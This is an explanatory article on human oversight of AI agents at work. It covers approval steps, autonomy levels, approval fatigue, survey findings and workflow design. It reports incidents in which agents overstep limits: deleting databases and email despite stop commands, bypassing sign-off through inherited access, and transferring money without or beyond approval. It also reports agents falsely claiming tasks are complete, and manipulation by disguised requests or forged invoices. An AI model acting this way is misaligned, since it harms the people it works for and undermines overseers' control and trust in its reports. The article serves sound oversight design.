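# Human Oversight of AI Agents at Work: Approval, Escalation and the Employees Who Supervise

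## What does it mean to supervise an AI agent at work?

Human oversight of AI agents is the work people do to direct, approve, monitor or review tasks that software carries out on their behalf. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, describe oversight in general as a deliberate, often explicitly assigned activity in which people watch an AI system and step in when professional judgment, agreed criteria or the law calls for it. Any employee who does this work is a supervisor, whatever their job title. The supervisor is often also the agent's user. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, treat "user" and "overseer" as roles that one person can hold at once, as when a radiologist works with a diagnostic system and also overrides its mistakes.

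### Agents and tool calls

An AI agent is software that uses a language model and tools to carry out a task in several steps. A chatbot runs on the same kind of model, but in an agent, the software around the model turns some of its output into operations on other systems.

Each such request is a tool call. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, describe a typical call as the name of an operation plus its arguments, such as "send email" with a recipient and a text, or "update supplier" with a supplier number and a new bank account. The receiving system can check who is calling and whether the arguments have the right form. It then performs the operation and returns a result, which the model uses to produce the next call. This loop runs until the task ends or something stops it. Other agents work through the screen, with mouse and keyboard commands. They can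 use almost any program this way, but software has a harder time checking what a click will do than what a tool call will do.

Products vary in how much of this they do. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 30 widely used agents. To be included, a product had to manage at least three tool calls on its own, work from a general goal without step-by-step instructions, and have write access, meaning that it can change things as well as read them.

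Suppose a company uses an agent to handle supplier invoices. The agent reads invoices from a mailbox, matches them to purchase orders, emails suppliers about discrepancies, changes a supplier's bank details when the supplier reports a new account, and prepares payments. Microsoft sells a similar agent with less authority. Its *FAQ for Payables Agent* describes software that watches a mailbox for PDF invoices, identifies the supplier, suggests how to book each line and creates a draft, which it never posts without a person's approval. Version 27.3 added matching to purchase orders, according to Dynamics Communities' *Purchase Order Matching with the Business Central Payables Agent*. Most of the risk in the example comes from letting the agent change bank details.

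### What changes when software acts

If a clerk asks a chatbot whether an invoice matches an order and gets a wrong answer, the clerk can still check the order before acting. Staufer and colleagues note that chatbots often cause harm indirectly, when a person acts on their output, whereas an agent can cause harm directly. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied 695 documented incidents and similarly concluded that, with more autonomy, an error becomes a change already made to files, systems or other people's affairs rather than an answer the user can dispute. In one mild case, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31 on the journalist's card.

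So the supervisor has to check more than whether a text is true. A tool call can pass every format test and still be wrong, such as a payment to the wrong one of two suppliers with similar names. Calls that are harmless individually can also cause harm in combination, which Zhu and Cai class as a problem of composition. For example, the invoice agent may have permission to change bank details and prepare payments. If it acts on a forged letter about a "new account", those two permitted steps send the company's money to a thief.

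Checking an AI agent's finished work does not show everything the agent did along the way. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) separates the code a programming agent produces from the actions it takes while producing it, because a command can delete data, or reading a file can expose a password, without leaving a trace in the code. Similarly, an accounting agent could prepare a correct payment run but also email one supplier's price list to a competitor.

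*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how the amount a supervisor has to check has also grown. With older predictive systems, a person checked a single output, such as a risk score. Chatbots added long texts that often have no single correct answer to compare them with. Agents add a stream of intermediate actions, which they produce faster than anyone can meaningfully review.

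### Before, during and after the action

A person can supervise an AI agent by approving actions before they happen, watching the agent and interrupting it when needed, or reviewing its work afterwards. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual labels as "in the loop" for approving each decision, "on the loop" for monitoring and stepping in, and "over the loop" for setting objectives and reviewing overall performance. People use these labels loosely. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, offer a sharper test, which amounts to asking what happens if the person does nothing. If the action doesn't go ahead, it depends on the person's approval; otherwise, the person can at most stop it.

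**Approving beforehand** can prevent a bad action only if the action reaches a reviewer who recognises it as bad. Wang and colleagues report that someone used a request that looked like routine administration to get a financial firm's agent to export 45,000 customer records, with no approval step to stop it. At Amazon, a coding agent called Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access and so bypassed the two-person sign-off for production changes, and a cloud service in mainland China went down for about 13 hours. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also treats approval of every action as impossible once agents carry out long chains of them, and recommends fixed intervention points instead.

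**Watching** works if the harm unfolds slowly enough, the supervisor can see it, and the stop control stops the agent. Each of these conditions can fail. In one incident that Wang and colleagues collected, a coding agent deleted a company's production database and its backups in roughly nine seconds. In another case, an alignment director at Meta saw an agent begin to mass-delete her email and sent repeated stop commands from her phone, to no effect. She had to get to her computer to end the program, and by then the agent had permanently deleted more than 200 messages. Buyers also cannot assume that a stop control exists. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents they examined, and on some business platforms the only option is to stop every agent at once.

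**Reviewing afterwards** can lead to a repair if the damage is reversible, and it can prevent similar mistakes, but it cannot prevent the action under review. A Google coding agent that was supposed to clear one project's cache deleted a whole drive partition with a command that skips the recycle bin. Attempts to recover the data largely failed, so a later review could not have helped that user much. This kind of review scales well, but reviewers discover individual harm late.

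A reviewer can prevent an error only if the agent's action has not yet taken effect, however long ago the agent finished its part. Baum and Laux point out that if a system holds its decisions until someone has reviewed the batch, that person can still intervene in time. For example, a clerk who checks the day's payments at five o'clock, before the bank receives them, can prevent errors that a check at nine the next morning would only find.

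For the invoice agent, the positions might fall like this:

| Step | Where a person could stand | What the person can prevent | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and matching invoices | Reviews a sample each week | The same mismatch on later invoices | A mismatch outside the sample |
| Emailing suppliers | Watches an outbox that holds each message for some minutes | A message that someone notices in time | Anything sent while nobody is looking |
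| Changing bank details | Approves each change | A switch to a thief's account | A forgery that also convinces the reviewer |
| Preparing payments | Approves the batch before release | Duplicates and wrong amounts | An account that was already false in the register |

Microsoft's product combines all these positions. Users can stop a task at any point, and a timeline records every step for later inspection. When the agent creates a new supplier, the record stays blocked until a person unblocks it. According to Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview*, approving a supplier and its bank account usually involves calling back the supplier's finance department. The call gives the reviewer evidence that did not come from the agent or the invoice.

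For Baum and Laux, an overseer is someone outside the process who is prepared and able to correct it, so they treat a person who must click "approve" before anything can move as part of the process. Faas and colleagues conclude from this that a gate people pass as a matter of routine provides no oversight at all. This is stricter than common usage, and the Singapore document counts approval checkpoints as oversight. But the distinction reflects a real conflict, because a clerk whose job is to get suppliers paid on time has a reason to approve payments.

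### Levels of automation and user roles

Engineers were classifying these arrangements long before language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) recounts that Sheridan and Verplank devised a ten-level scale of automation for operating undersea equipment remotely, which Parasuraman and colleagues later refined. At level 5 of the refined scale, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6, it proceeds unless the human vetoes the action within a limited time. If the clerk who reviews a change to bank details is at lunch, a level 5 agent leaves the details alone, but a level 6 agent changes them when the time runs out.

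Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, built a scale for agents around the role of the user. Applied to invoices, it runs from least to most autonomy:

- **Operator:** the clerk does the work and calls on the agent for help with parts of it.
- **Collaborator:** clerk and agent divide the work, and the clerk can take over any of it.
- **Consultant:** the agent plans and acts, and asks the clerk for knowledge and preferences along the way.
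- **Approver:** the agent turns to the clerk only when it is stuck, needs a password or similar, or wants to do something consequential.
- **Observer:** the clerk can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch, and that is all.

Feng and colleagues argue that the level is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. Designers can require even a very capable agent to ask before each step. The person's role can also shift without anyone deciding that it should. Staufer and colleagues found that people on business platforms configure agents closely by hand, but the finished agents often run at the upper three levels, triggered by an incoming email or a database change with nobody present.

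### Counting good and bad decisions

Whichever position a reviewer holds, there are two ways to get a decision wrong. The catch rate is the share of harmful or faulty actions that the reviewer refuses or corrects. A false refusal is a sound action that the reviewer blocks. Suppose the invoice agent proposes 100 actions and 5 of them are bad:

| Reviewer | Bad actions refused (of 5) | Sound actions refused (of 95) | Actions approved | Catch rate |
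|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 0 | 95 | 100% |
| Ben | 0 | 5 | 95 | 0% |
| Chloe | 4 | 16 | 80 | 80% |
| Dev | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0% |

Ana and Ben both approve 95% of the actions they review, but Ana has made no mistakes and Ben has made ten. Chloe refuses far more than either of them, yet she still approves one bad action while 16 sound ones wait in a queue. Dev has stopped reading the actions and approves them all, which puts his approval rate only five percentage points above Ana's.

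*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts, which ask a person to accept or refuse one tool call. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click through by reflex. That may well be true, but the approval rate does not establish it. Anthropic says most of the prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, and if 3% of them deserved a refusal, flawless reviewers would also approve 97%. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, which is a better clue, though they may reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach.

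An approval rate is informative only when you know how many of the actions were bad. If 5 of 100 actions were bad and a reviewer approved 97, the reviewer caught at most 3 of the 5, or 60%. This percentage also weights all errors equally, although wrongly approving one change of bank details can cost more than a year of misfiled invoices.

Three terms describe how a reviewer like Ana can start to decide the way Dev does. Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its risks warrant, usually after it has worked well for a time. Automation bias means accepting the system's output over other evidence, as when a clerk trusts the agent's "match" even though the order open on the desk contradicts it. Approval fatigue means taking less care with permission prompts as one answers more of them.

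## What do employees who supervise agents spend their time on?

Besides answering permission prompts, supervisors decide which tasks to give the agent, write standing instructions, watch the agent work, interrupt it, review the results and repair mistakes. A clerk who supervises the invoice agent might spend an hour writing rules about which suppliers need a phone call, answer a dozen prompts over the day, and spend the next morning correcting a supplier's invoice that the agent booked twice.

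The best data on this work concern programmers. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled nearly a million tool calls from agents that customers had built on the company's models. Software engineering accounted for almost half, while customer service, sales and finance each made up no more than a few percent. Anthropic notes that counting calls favours software, because coding agents make many calls per task.

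Two recent studies asked programmers directly. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. They recruited 124 through social media posts and referrals, mostly on LinkedIn, and 79 through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research. They discarded almost two-thirds of the 583 submissions they received, including 251 that came in too fast to be credible. The main results were in the same direction in both groups. But the respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, and nearly two-thirds of them live in the United States.

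Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners over the summer of 2026, then surveyed 115 to see whether the same patterns held more widely. Of the 115 survey respondents, 107 answered the questions about permissions. More than half of the respondents work in Sweden or Brazil. The researchers recruited them through contacts, Reddit and social media, so people with strong feelings about permissions may have been more likely to reply.

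### Delegating and setting limits

Supervisors mostly decide what the agent should do and let it decide how. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to analyze about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and attribute each meaningful decision to the person or the agent. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change or which commands to run.

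A typical session had about four rounds of instruction and work. Each instruction led to around ten actions and 2,400 words of output on average, so someone who sent four messages could have more than 9,000 words to read. Experts in the subject, who are best able to check an agent's work, also had more of it to check. Each of their messages typically led to 12 actions and 3,200 words, compared with five actions and 600 words for a novice's.

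Employees still do some tasks themselves instead of giving them to an agent. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 59% of developers kept a task when doing it themselves would be quicker or easier, and 38% did so when guiding and correcting the agent would take more effort than the task. About half kept work because they wanted to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill.

Once developers delegate, the autonomy they give an agent varies more between developers than between activities. Wu and colleagues asked them to rate their agents' autonomy from 1 (close supervision) to 5 (independent work) in 11 activities. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in the ratings, and differences between activities explained 2.1%. The activity still made some difference, as 53% of respondents gave agents high autonomy in testing, compared with 34% in planning. Yet 12% supervised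 agents closely in testing, and 13% let them work independently in planning.

The other 70% of the variation combines individual preferences about particular activities, factors the survey did not measure, and noise, so the result doesn't mean that each developer applies one fixed level of trust everywhere. It does suggest that two colleagues doing the same job may supervise the same agent very differently if their company leaves the settings to individuals. Wu and colleagues recommend that teams agree on permissions together.

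Supervisors can also write down limits in advance. About half of the practitioners Salerno and colleagues surveyed did this, and one interviewee described directories the agent could not touch and commands it could not use. In the other survey, 53% of developers restricted their agents' access.

Standing instructions can loosen supervision as well as tighten it. An allow rule, for example, lets an agent take a class of actions without asking for approval. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow rule by hand for shell commands (typed instructions that run programs and manage files). That share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

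Most of these rules appear to be very broad. Anthropic's figures are 5% for users who allow any shell command and another 43% for those who allow anything that runs through a programming language such as Python. The second permission is nearly as broad in practice, because a Python program can also delete files or send data elsewhere. If both figures are shares of all command-line users, as they seem to be, then almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote at least one broad one. Similarly, a clerk supervising the invoice agent might tire of confirming suppliers' new phone numbers and allow all changes to supplier records, including changes to bank details.

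Other users skip the rules and turn off the prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts, and 62% of users had at some point used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. These figures predate August 2026, when Anthropic began making an automated check the default on most of its plans.

### Answering permission prompts

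The 97% approval rate covers only the requests that still reach a person. It excludes every action that a user has already allowed with an allow rule or a setting that bypasses prompts.

People handle the remaining prompts differently. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 47.7% of respondents said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. Some looked for a particular detail, such as the file name (31.8%) or the command or title (25.2%). A third said they had become less careful over time. Yet when another question asked about permissions in general, 70.1% said they paid close attention. People seem to rate their vigilance higher when asked about it in general than when asked what they do with a prompt.

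The interviews help explain the skimming. One practitioner said that reading everything would defeat the purpose of a faster tool, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another, with three hours to deliver a piece of work, said "I'm not going to read anything" and relied on a test at the end.

Practitioners try to save their attention for requests that look risky. In the same survey, 76.6% took more care when checking requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% did so for unexpected requests. Almost everyone was more comfortable with read-only access. 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, 58.9% said the same of email or other personal information, and 56.1% of full administrator rights.

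These limits may not be practical for other kinds of work. A programmer can get plenty of use out of an agent without giving it access to email, but an agent that processes emailed invoices needs to read the mailbox.

Many developers who say they review an agent's code carefully still approve some of its actions without close review. Wu and colleagues asked how often respondents did this for seven types of action. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type without close review. Among the other 97 developers, the figure was 67%, and the difference could be due to chance.

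The 61% is a broad measure because it includes anyone who often approves even one of the seven types of action without close review. Approving a familiar, harmless command at a glance can be sensible, and Wu and colleagues treat the answers as reported habits rather than mistakes. They also did not ask about allow rules, so some respondents may rarely see certain prompts. The answers for individual types of action are more informative. Across all respondents, 36% often approved access to the internet or connected tools without close review, and 21% did so for reading passwords and other sensitive files, which is harder to defend.

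Developers who inspected diffs, which show line by line what a change adds and removes, were less likely to carelessly approve four of the more serious types of action, including destructive commands and access to personal data. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives the reviewer something concrete to check. Cautious people may also be more likely to read both diffs and approval prompts.

Among developers who were aware of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who were not aware of any. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. However, the unaware group had only 46 people, and the survey cannot show whether the awareness or the habit came first. Still, the result gives little support to the hope that telling employees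 about incidents will by itself make them read approval prompts.

Other surveys are more reassuring. *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (Salivio, 2026) reports that 63% of the 1,100 developers and other technology workers in a Stack Overflow survey said they rarely or never let agents complete tasks without human intervention. This can be true even though many sessions run with approval prompts off, because someone who starts an agent, lets it run uninterrupted for ten minutes and then reads the result has intervened in the task without approving any of the agent's actions.

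### Watching and interrupting

As people gain experience with Claude Code, they approve fewer actions one by one and interrupt the agent more often. Anthropic reported in its February study that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rose from 5% of turns to around 9%, where a turn is the work the agent does between receiving a person's message and stopping.

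Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent, but now let it work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, since a user who has switched off approvals can no longer refuse an action and has to interrupt instead. But the change is modest. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* summarises the same data as showing that experienced users "don't intervene much more often", and they still let about 91% of turns run without interruption. Some of the difference may also come from who keeps using the product rather than from experience, since people who reach 750 sessions are those who liked it enough to stay.

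More interruptions do not necessarily mean more harmful actions are stopped. When Anthropic had its model classify 500,000 interruptions, it found that users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). The next most common reason was that the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Some users interrupted because they already had the help they needed.

The developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues gave similar reasons. More than half said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when necessary. They most often stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or had changed more than they asked (51%). Only 34% named a risky or destructive command. Much of this supervision therefore consists of correcting misunderstandings and poor plans, and being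 good at that doesn't necessarily make a developer good at spotting dangerous commands.

The time someone has to spend watching an agent varies widely. In Anthropic's February data, the median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but one in a thousand ran for more than 45 minutes. Few people will watch a screen for that long. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 40.2% of practitioners said they sometimes let agents run with little active monitoring, which one described as crossing their fingers.

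### Reviewing and repairing

Salerno and colleagues found that 73.9% of practitioners reviewed the agent's changes by hand, 67.0% checked logs or the agent's account of its reasoning, and 39.1% used another tool or agent. But 42.1% sometimes stopped reading the reasoning early or skipped it because of lack of time, fatigue or the amount of it. To have a record they could go back to, 57.9% asked for persistent information or audit logs.

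Few developers seem to check such records now. In Wu and colleagues' survey, only 20% of respondents logged or audited what their agents did, while 56% inspected diffs, which don't show actions that don't change the code.

The code itself is hard to review. In the same survey, 55% of developers had trouble with changes that were large or spanned several files, and 51% found it hard to spot problems in code that looked plausible. More than two-thirds agreed that line-by-line reading could not keep up with the amount of code that agents produce. Half said they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

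Supervisors spend some of their time dealing with problems in agents' work. Wu and colleagues report that 41% of developers often saw agents say a task was complete when parts were missing or broken. They also report that 37% often had to restart sessions that had become too long or confused, and 25% often lost progress when the agent's working context reset unexpectedly. One developer described spending more time "explaining the codebase and correcting assumptions". Agents can also create work by doing too much. An interviewee in the other study gave an agent access to a whole workspace to change one project, and it changed other projects too.

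It's hard to say how much time people spend cleaning up after agents. Anthropic found that the share of Claude Code sessions devoted to fixing broken code fell from 33% in October 2025 to 19% in April 2026. The decline is encouraging, but the category includes old bugs written by people as well as new errors from agents, and it misses repairs made during sessions with another purpose.

### How much of the working week it takes

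*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to answering this question, though only for one company. The study of Anthropic's staff combines employment records, usage data, surveys and calendars with 17 interviews, according to *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese news account by 华尔街见闻. By August 2026, the agents that employees directed interactively were working six hours for every hour an employee worked.

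Wilmers and colleagues calculate that reading everything their agents produce would take even employees in non-technical jobs half the working week. Instead, staff have built tools that show what the agents are doing, and they monitor whole pipelines of agents. The researchers call this "meta-work".

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'*, reports from the same study that meta-work grew from 10% to 22% of employees' interactive Claude sessions. The figure covers one company and counts sessions rather than hours, so it doesn't show that the time people spend managing agents doubled. Meta-work also includes sessions spent building a monitoring dashboard, which is not quite the same as managing another agent. The six-month period in the article applies to a different result, a fivefold increase in the code changes that engineers submitted.

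According to the article, agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in sessions waiting for a person. This figure doesn't measure how busy supervisors are, because the person may be in a meeting, working with a different agent or having lunch. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that Wilmers and colleagues never discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. If it doesn't, the waiting matters little, and hurrying people through approvals to reduce it could do more harm than good.

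Anthropic is also an unusual employer because it sells the agent and its staff get new models early. One employee described an "eternal pressure" to move fast and use Claude for everything. Anthropic's experience may show where other companies are heading, but its numbers are a poor guide to how an accounts department spends its time today.

### Customer service, finance and operations

There is little evidence from these fields, and much of it shows that people use agents without showing what supervising them involves. In the Stack Overflow survey, financial technology had the highest share of daily agent users, at 55%. But Salivio describes the respondents as developers and technology professionals, so the figure is little help in understanding the work of a clerk who approves payments or a service worker who takes over angry customers' cases.

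Anthropic's February study estimated that a person was involved in some way in 73% of tool calls from its customers' agents. The share was lower for complex work (67%) than for the simplest tasks (87%), possibly because approving each step becomes impractical as the steps multiply. However, Anthropic used a model to infer human involvement from the surrounding text, so the estimate does not capture reviews that took place later in a customer's own systems or show whether the person involved read anything before clicking.

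At Anthropic, Wilmers and colleagues found that sales staff each closed more deals and the company processed more contracts as agents spread. 华尔街见闻 adds that output rose in accounts payable, and that an administrative assistant built an agent to handle scheduling and sort email. These results are about productivity and don't show how many of the extra contracts or invoices a person checked, or how well.

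The most recent field evidence, Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), is based on 66 interviews about how work was changing at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees reported few layoffs but less hiring, and said the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around it. Interviewees can describe such changes, but measuring how many minutes a claims handler spends on each approval would require logs or direct observation.

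Until someone collects that kind of data, the software findings are the best available guide to other jobs, though supervision in those jobs is likely to differ. Programmers can often run a test or restore an earlier version of a file, while a customer service supervisor can't take back an email the customer has already read. But a finance department may already have different people prepare and approve payments, a separation many individual programmers don't have.

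### Workload and fatigue

Developers generally say that agents lighten their work but that supervising them is demanding. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 83% agreed that agents reduced their workload, and 72% that agents reduced the mental effort of tasks. Yet 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. Half of all respondents reported both a reduced workload and at least five activities this demanding.

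An agent can take away hours of typing and leave a shorter day made up mostly of difficult judgments. The hardest part was checking work that developers had not done themselves: 59% gave one of the top two ratings to understanding code that wasn't theirs, 58% to tracking changes across files, sessions or agents, and 57% to not knowing whether the output was right or finished. One developer said that moving from writing code to mostly reviewing it changed how fatigue felt "over a long work week".

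Developers who found supervision more demanding also tended to report less satisfaction with their work and more doubt about their own way of working. The correlations were modest, and they don't establish which causes which, because developers who already dislike their job may find every part of it more demanding.

In a survey of 1,488 US workers by Boston Consulting Group and the University of California, Riverside, those whose work involved a high degree of AI oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. These figures compare workers' ratings of themselves, so they don't measure how much time oversight takes. Employers may also assign the most oversight to people whose jobs were already demanding, and a survey taken at one point in time can't separate that from the effect of oversight.

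The same survey linked AI to less burnout where it had taken over repetitive tasks. This finding is also correlational, but it suggests that the effect on an employee depends on which tasks the agent removes as well as which it adds. A clerk who no longer types in invoices but has to approve 200 supplier changes a day may have exchanged one repetitive task for another.

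## How does an approval step work?

An approval step is software that holds back a tool call until a person accepts or refuses it. Suppose the invoice agent wants to pay a supplier $75,000 to an account already on file, and company policy requires a finance manager to approve any payment above $50,000. The payment then goes through seven steps:

1. The agent proposes a tool call: "send payment", with a supplier, account, amount and invoice number.
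2. A rule compares the amount with the limit and finds that the payment needs approval.
3. The software pauses the agent and saves its work.
4. A request goes to a finance manager.
5. The manager accepts, edits or refuses the payment.
6. The software sends exactly the payment the manager saw, or sends nothing.
7. A log records who decided what, and when.

The figures come from an example in *CAGE-1* (2026), a framework for evaluating the controls on companies' agents. In the example, the tool prepares the payment, but the bank receives no instruction until finance approves the payment.

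### Proposing and sorting

The software around the model carries out its tool calls, so the approval step belongs in that software or in the payment system. An instruction such as "always ask before paying" leaves the model to decide whether to ask.

*Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tested how well four models respect approvals in a simulated bank, where agents had to get permission through a review queue before moving money. Across nine audited tasks, agents carried out the financial action in 255 attempts. In 41 of these, they had no approval or used a different amount from the approved one. One agent read that its revised request was still pending, then transferred $51,800 when it had permission for only $43,650. The models ranged from no violations in 67 attempts (Grok 4.7) to 17 in 64 (Gemini 4 Argon). Five of the 41 violations were milder errors, in which the payment was $20.47 too low.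 A payment system that looked up the approval itself could have refused all 41.

Agent toolkits let developers specify which actions need approval. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* describes a toolkit in which a developer can mark a tool as always needing approval or write a function that requires it based on the tool's inputs, such as when an amount exceeds $50,000. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, recommends that fixed rules rather than a language model ultimately determine which actions need approval, because a forged invoice that misleads the agent could also mislead a second model that rates the risk.

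A rule's result can also change while the request waits. LangChain, which makes widely used agent toolkits, warns that its software runs the rule again when the agent resumes. If the rule no longer calls for approval, the tool runs and the software ignores the reviewer's answer, even a refusal. For example, if a rule requires approval only outside office hours, a payment proposed at 6 p.m. would wait for approval. If the manager refused it at 9 the next morning, it would still go through. This scenario is plausible because AWS suggests using the time of day as a risk signal. The system should store the rule's first result, or the rule should use only values that cannot change during the wait.

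### Pausing and saving the work

The manager may take hours to answer, so the software saves the agent's progress and frees the computer for other work. OpenAI's toolkit can save a run's state as text, which a company can store in a database and load later. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) proposes giving the agent a reference number for the pending approval and letting it process other invoices while it waits.

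Resuming an agent after a pause can repeat actions it has already taken. LangChain explains that its LangGraph toolkit restarts the whole step in which the pause occurred, so any code before the pause runs again. If that step emails the supplier to say that payment is on its way and then asks for approval, the supplier gets the email twice, the first time before anyone has approved the payment. LangChain advises developers to put such actions after the approval, or to write them so that repeating them has no further effect.

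If an approval takes weeks, the agent's software may change in the meantime. OpenAI recommends storing the software's version number with the saved work and keeping that version available to finish the work.

### Sending the request to the right person

In the *CAGE-1* example, the person requesting the payment can create payments but cannot approve one this large. Accountants call this separation of duties. Agents make this separation easier to lose because they often work on behalf of the employee who gave them the task. If a clerk tells an agent to make a payment and then approves it, the log shows a request from an agent and an approval from a person, but only one person was involved.

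Amazon Web Services (AWS) recommends the confirmation prompts built into its Bedrock agents when users approve their own requests, such as employees booking leave. When someone else must approve, it recommends pausing the workflow and sending a unique token to an approval application. The application shows the request to the reviewer and returns the token with the reviewer's answer. The workflow then continues or stops, depending on the answer.

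A toolkit can't come with a company's own rules on who may approve what. In the sample code in Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, the "Approve" button passes the word "admin" as the approver's name, and the code doesn't check whether the approver is also the requester. Another sample, for actions that need several approvers, stops one person from approving twice. These are teaching examples, and a company that adapts them needs to take the reviewer's identity from the login and check it against the request and the list of authorised approvers.

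### When nobody answers

LangGraph waits indefinitely for an answer by default. AWS lists approval steps without time limits as a common mistake, and recommends passing an unanswered request to someone else or defaulting to a safe outcome, usually blocking the action. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) lets the organisation choose whether to end the action or keep it on hold when time runs out. For the $75,000 payment, the worst result of either choice is a late fee and an annoyed supplier. If the system treated silence as consent, the approver would have only a veto, as in the level 6 arrangement described earlier.

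The right time limit for an approval depends on the work. One of Microsoft's sample rules requires two approvals within 30 minutes, while Cloudflare's expense example allows seven days, with a reminder after four hours and escalation after 24. The reminder and the escalation only write a line to a log, so the developer still has to connect them to email or chat. The code in Cloudflare's section on time limits checks that an approval has come back before continuing, but the code in its basic example doesn't. Anyone who builds on the basic example should let a test request expire and check whether the expense is still paid.

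### Showing the reviewer what will happen

The manager needs to see the supplier, account, amount and invoice, taken from the tool call and the company's own records. A summary written by the agent is a poor substitute. If the agent has accepted a forged letter about a supplier's change of bank, its summary will probably list the fraudulent account as correct.

*Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about the whole process: an agent that defines the approved result, or reports what happened, is vouching for itself. AWS does recommend giving reviewers the agent's reasoning, the data it used and the possible consequences. This can help a manager understand an odd request, as long as the manager has something independent to compare it with.

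Even a reviewer who sees the exact tool call may not know what it will do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compared approval in 15 systems and found that in most of them, users approve single commands or calls. A reviewer might see only the routine command "import supplier_updates.csv" when the file contains new bank details for 40 suppliers.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) found this problem in real incidents. The study analysed 290 public reports of agents, mostly coding agents, mishandling files between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, and the others described demonstrated attacks or weaknesses. User review played a part in 105 reports. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without approval prompts. In 31, the prompt lacked the information the user needed to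 make an informed decision, and some reports involved both problems. One prompt showed only a routine-looking command to run a setup script, but approving it authorised whatever code the script contained.

We can't learn from the reports how often approval prompts prevent harm, since people rarely post about a deletion they refused. User review was the least common of the three kinds of cause, contributing to 80 reports, compared with 218 for the software that runs the agents and 168 for the models' own mistakes or manipulation. Zhong and colleagues conclude that frequent, uninformative prompts push people to allow everything, so some of the 80 user-review cases may have started with bad approval prompts.

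The file system YoloFS lets an agent's commands run but holds all the changes in a protected layer until the user has seen which files the agent added, altered, renamed or deleted. In 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents using YoloFS noticed and undid the damage in 8. In the other 3, the changes stayed in the protected layer, where the user could still reject them, though a tired user might not. On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS succeeded as often as with an ordinary setup (99%) and interrupted the user less.

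An accounting system could similarly load the 40 bank details into a draft and show the old and new accounts side by side. This doesn't work for every action, since nobody can recall a letter after it is sent or undo the exposure of a password once an agent has read it. YoloFS therefore still requires approval before an agent opens sensitive files.

### Accepting, editing or refusing

A simple approval prompt lets the user answer yes or no. AWS's *Implement human-in-the-loop confirmation with Amazon Bedrock Agents* compares this kind of prompt, which Amazon calls user confirmation, with return of control. With user confirmation, the agent carries out the action if the user agrees. With return of control, the agent sends the prepared request to the company's application, which can let the user edit the request and then carries out the action itself.

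Editing a request avoids sending it back to the agent when a date is wrong, but it can invalidate earlier checks. In an AWS example, an agent checks a request for 3 days' leave against a balance of 5 days, and the employee then changes the request to 100 days. The application must check the final version, because the agent won't. It must also apply the approval rule again. If a clerk corrects a $45,000 payment to $54,000, the new amount is above the limit and needs the manager's approval, although the original did not. For approvals that happen in an outside system, LangChain advises treating a changed request as a new one.

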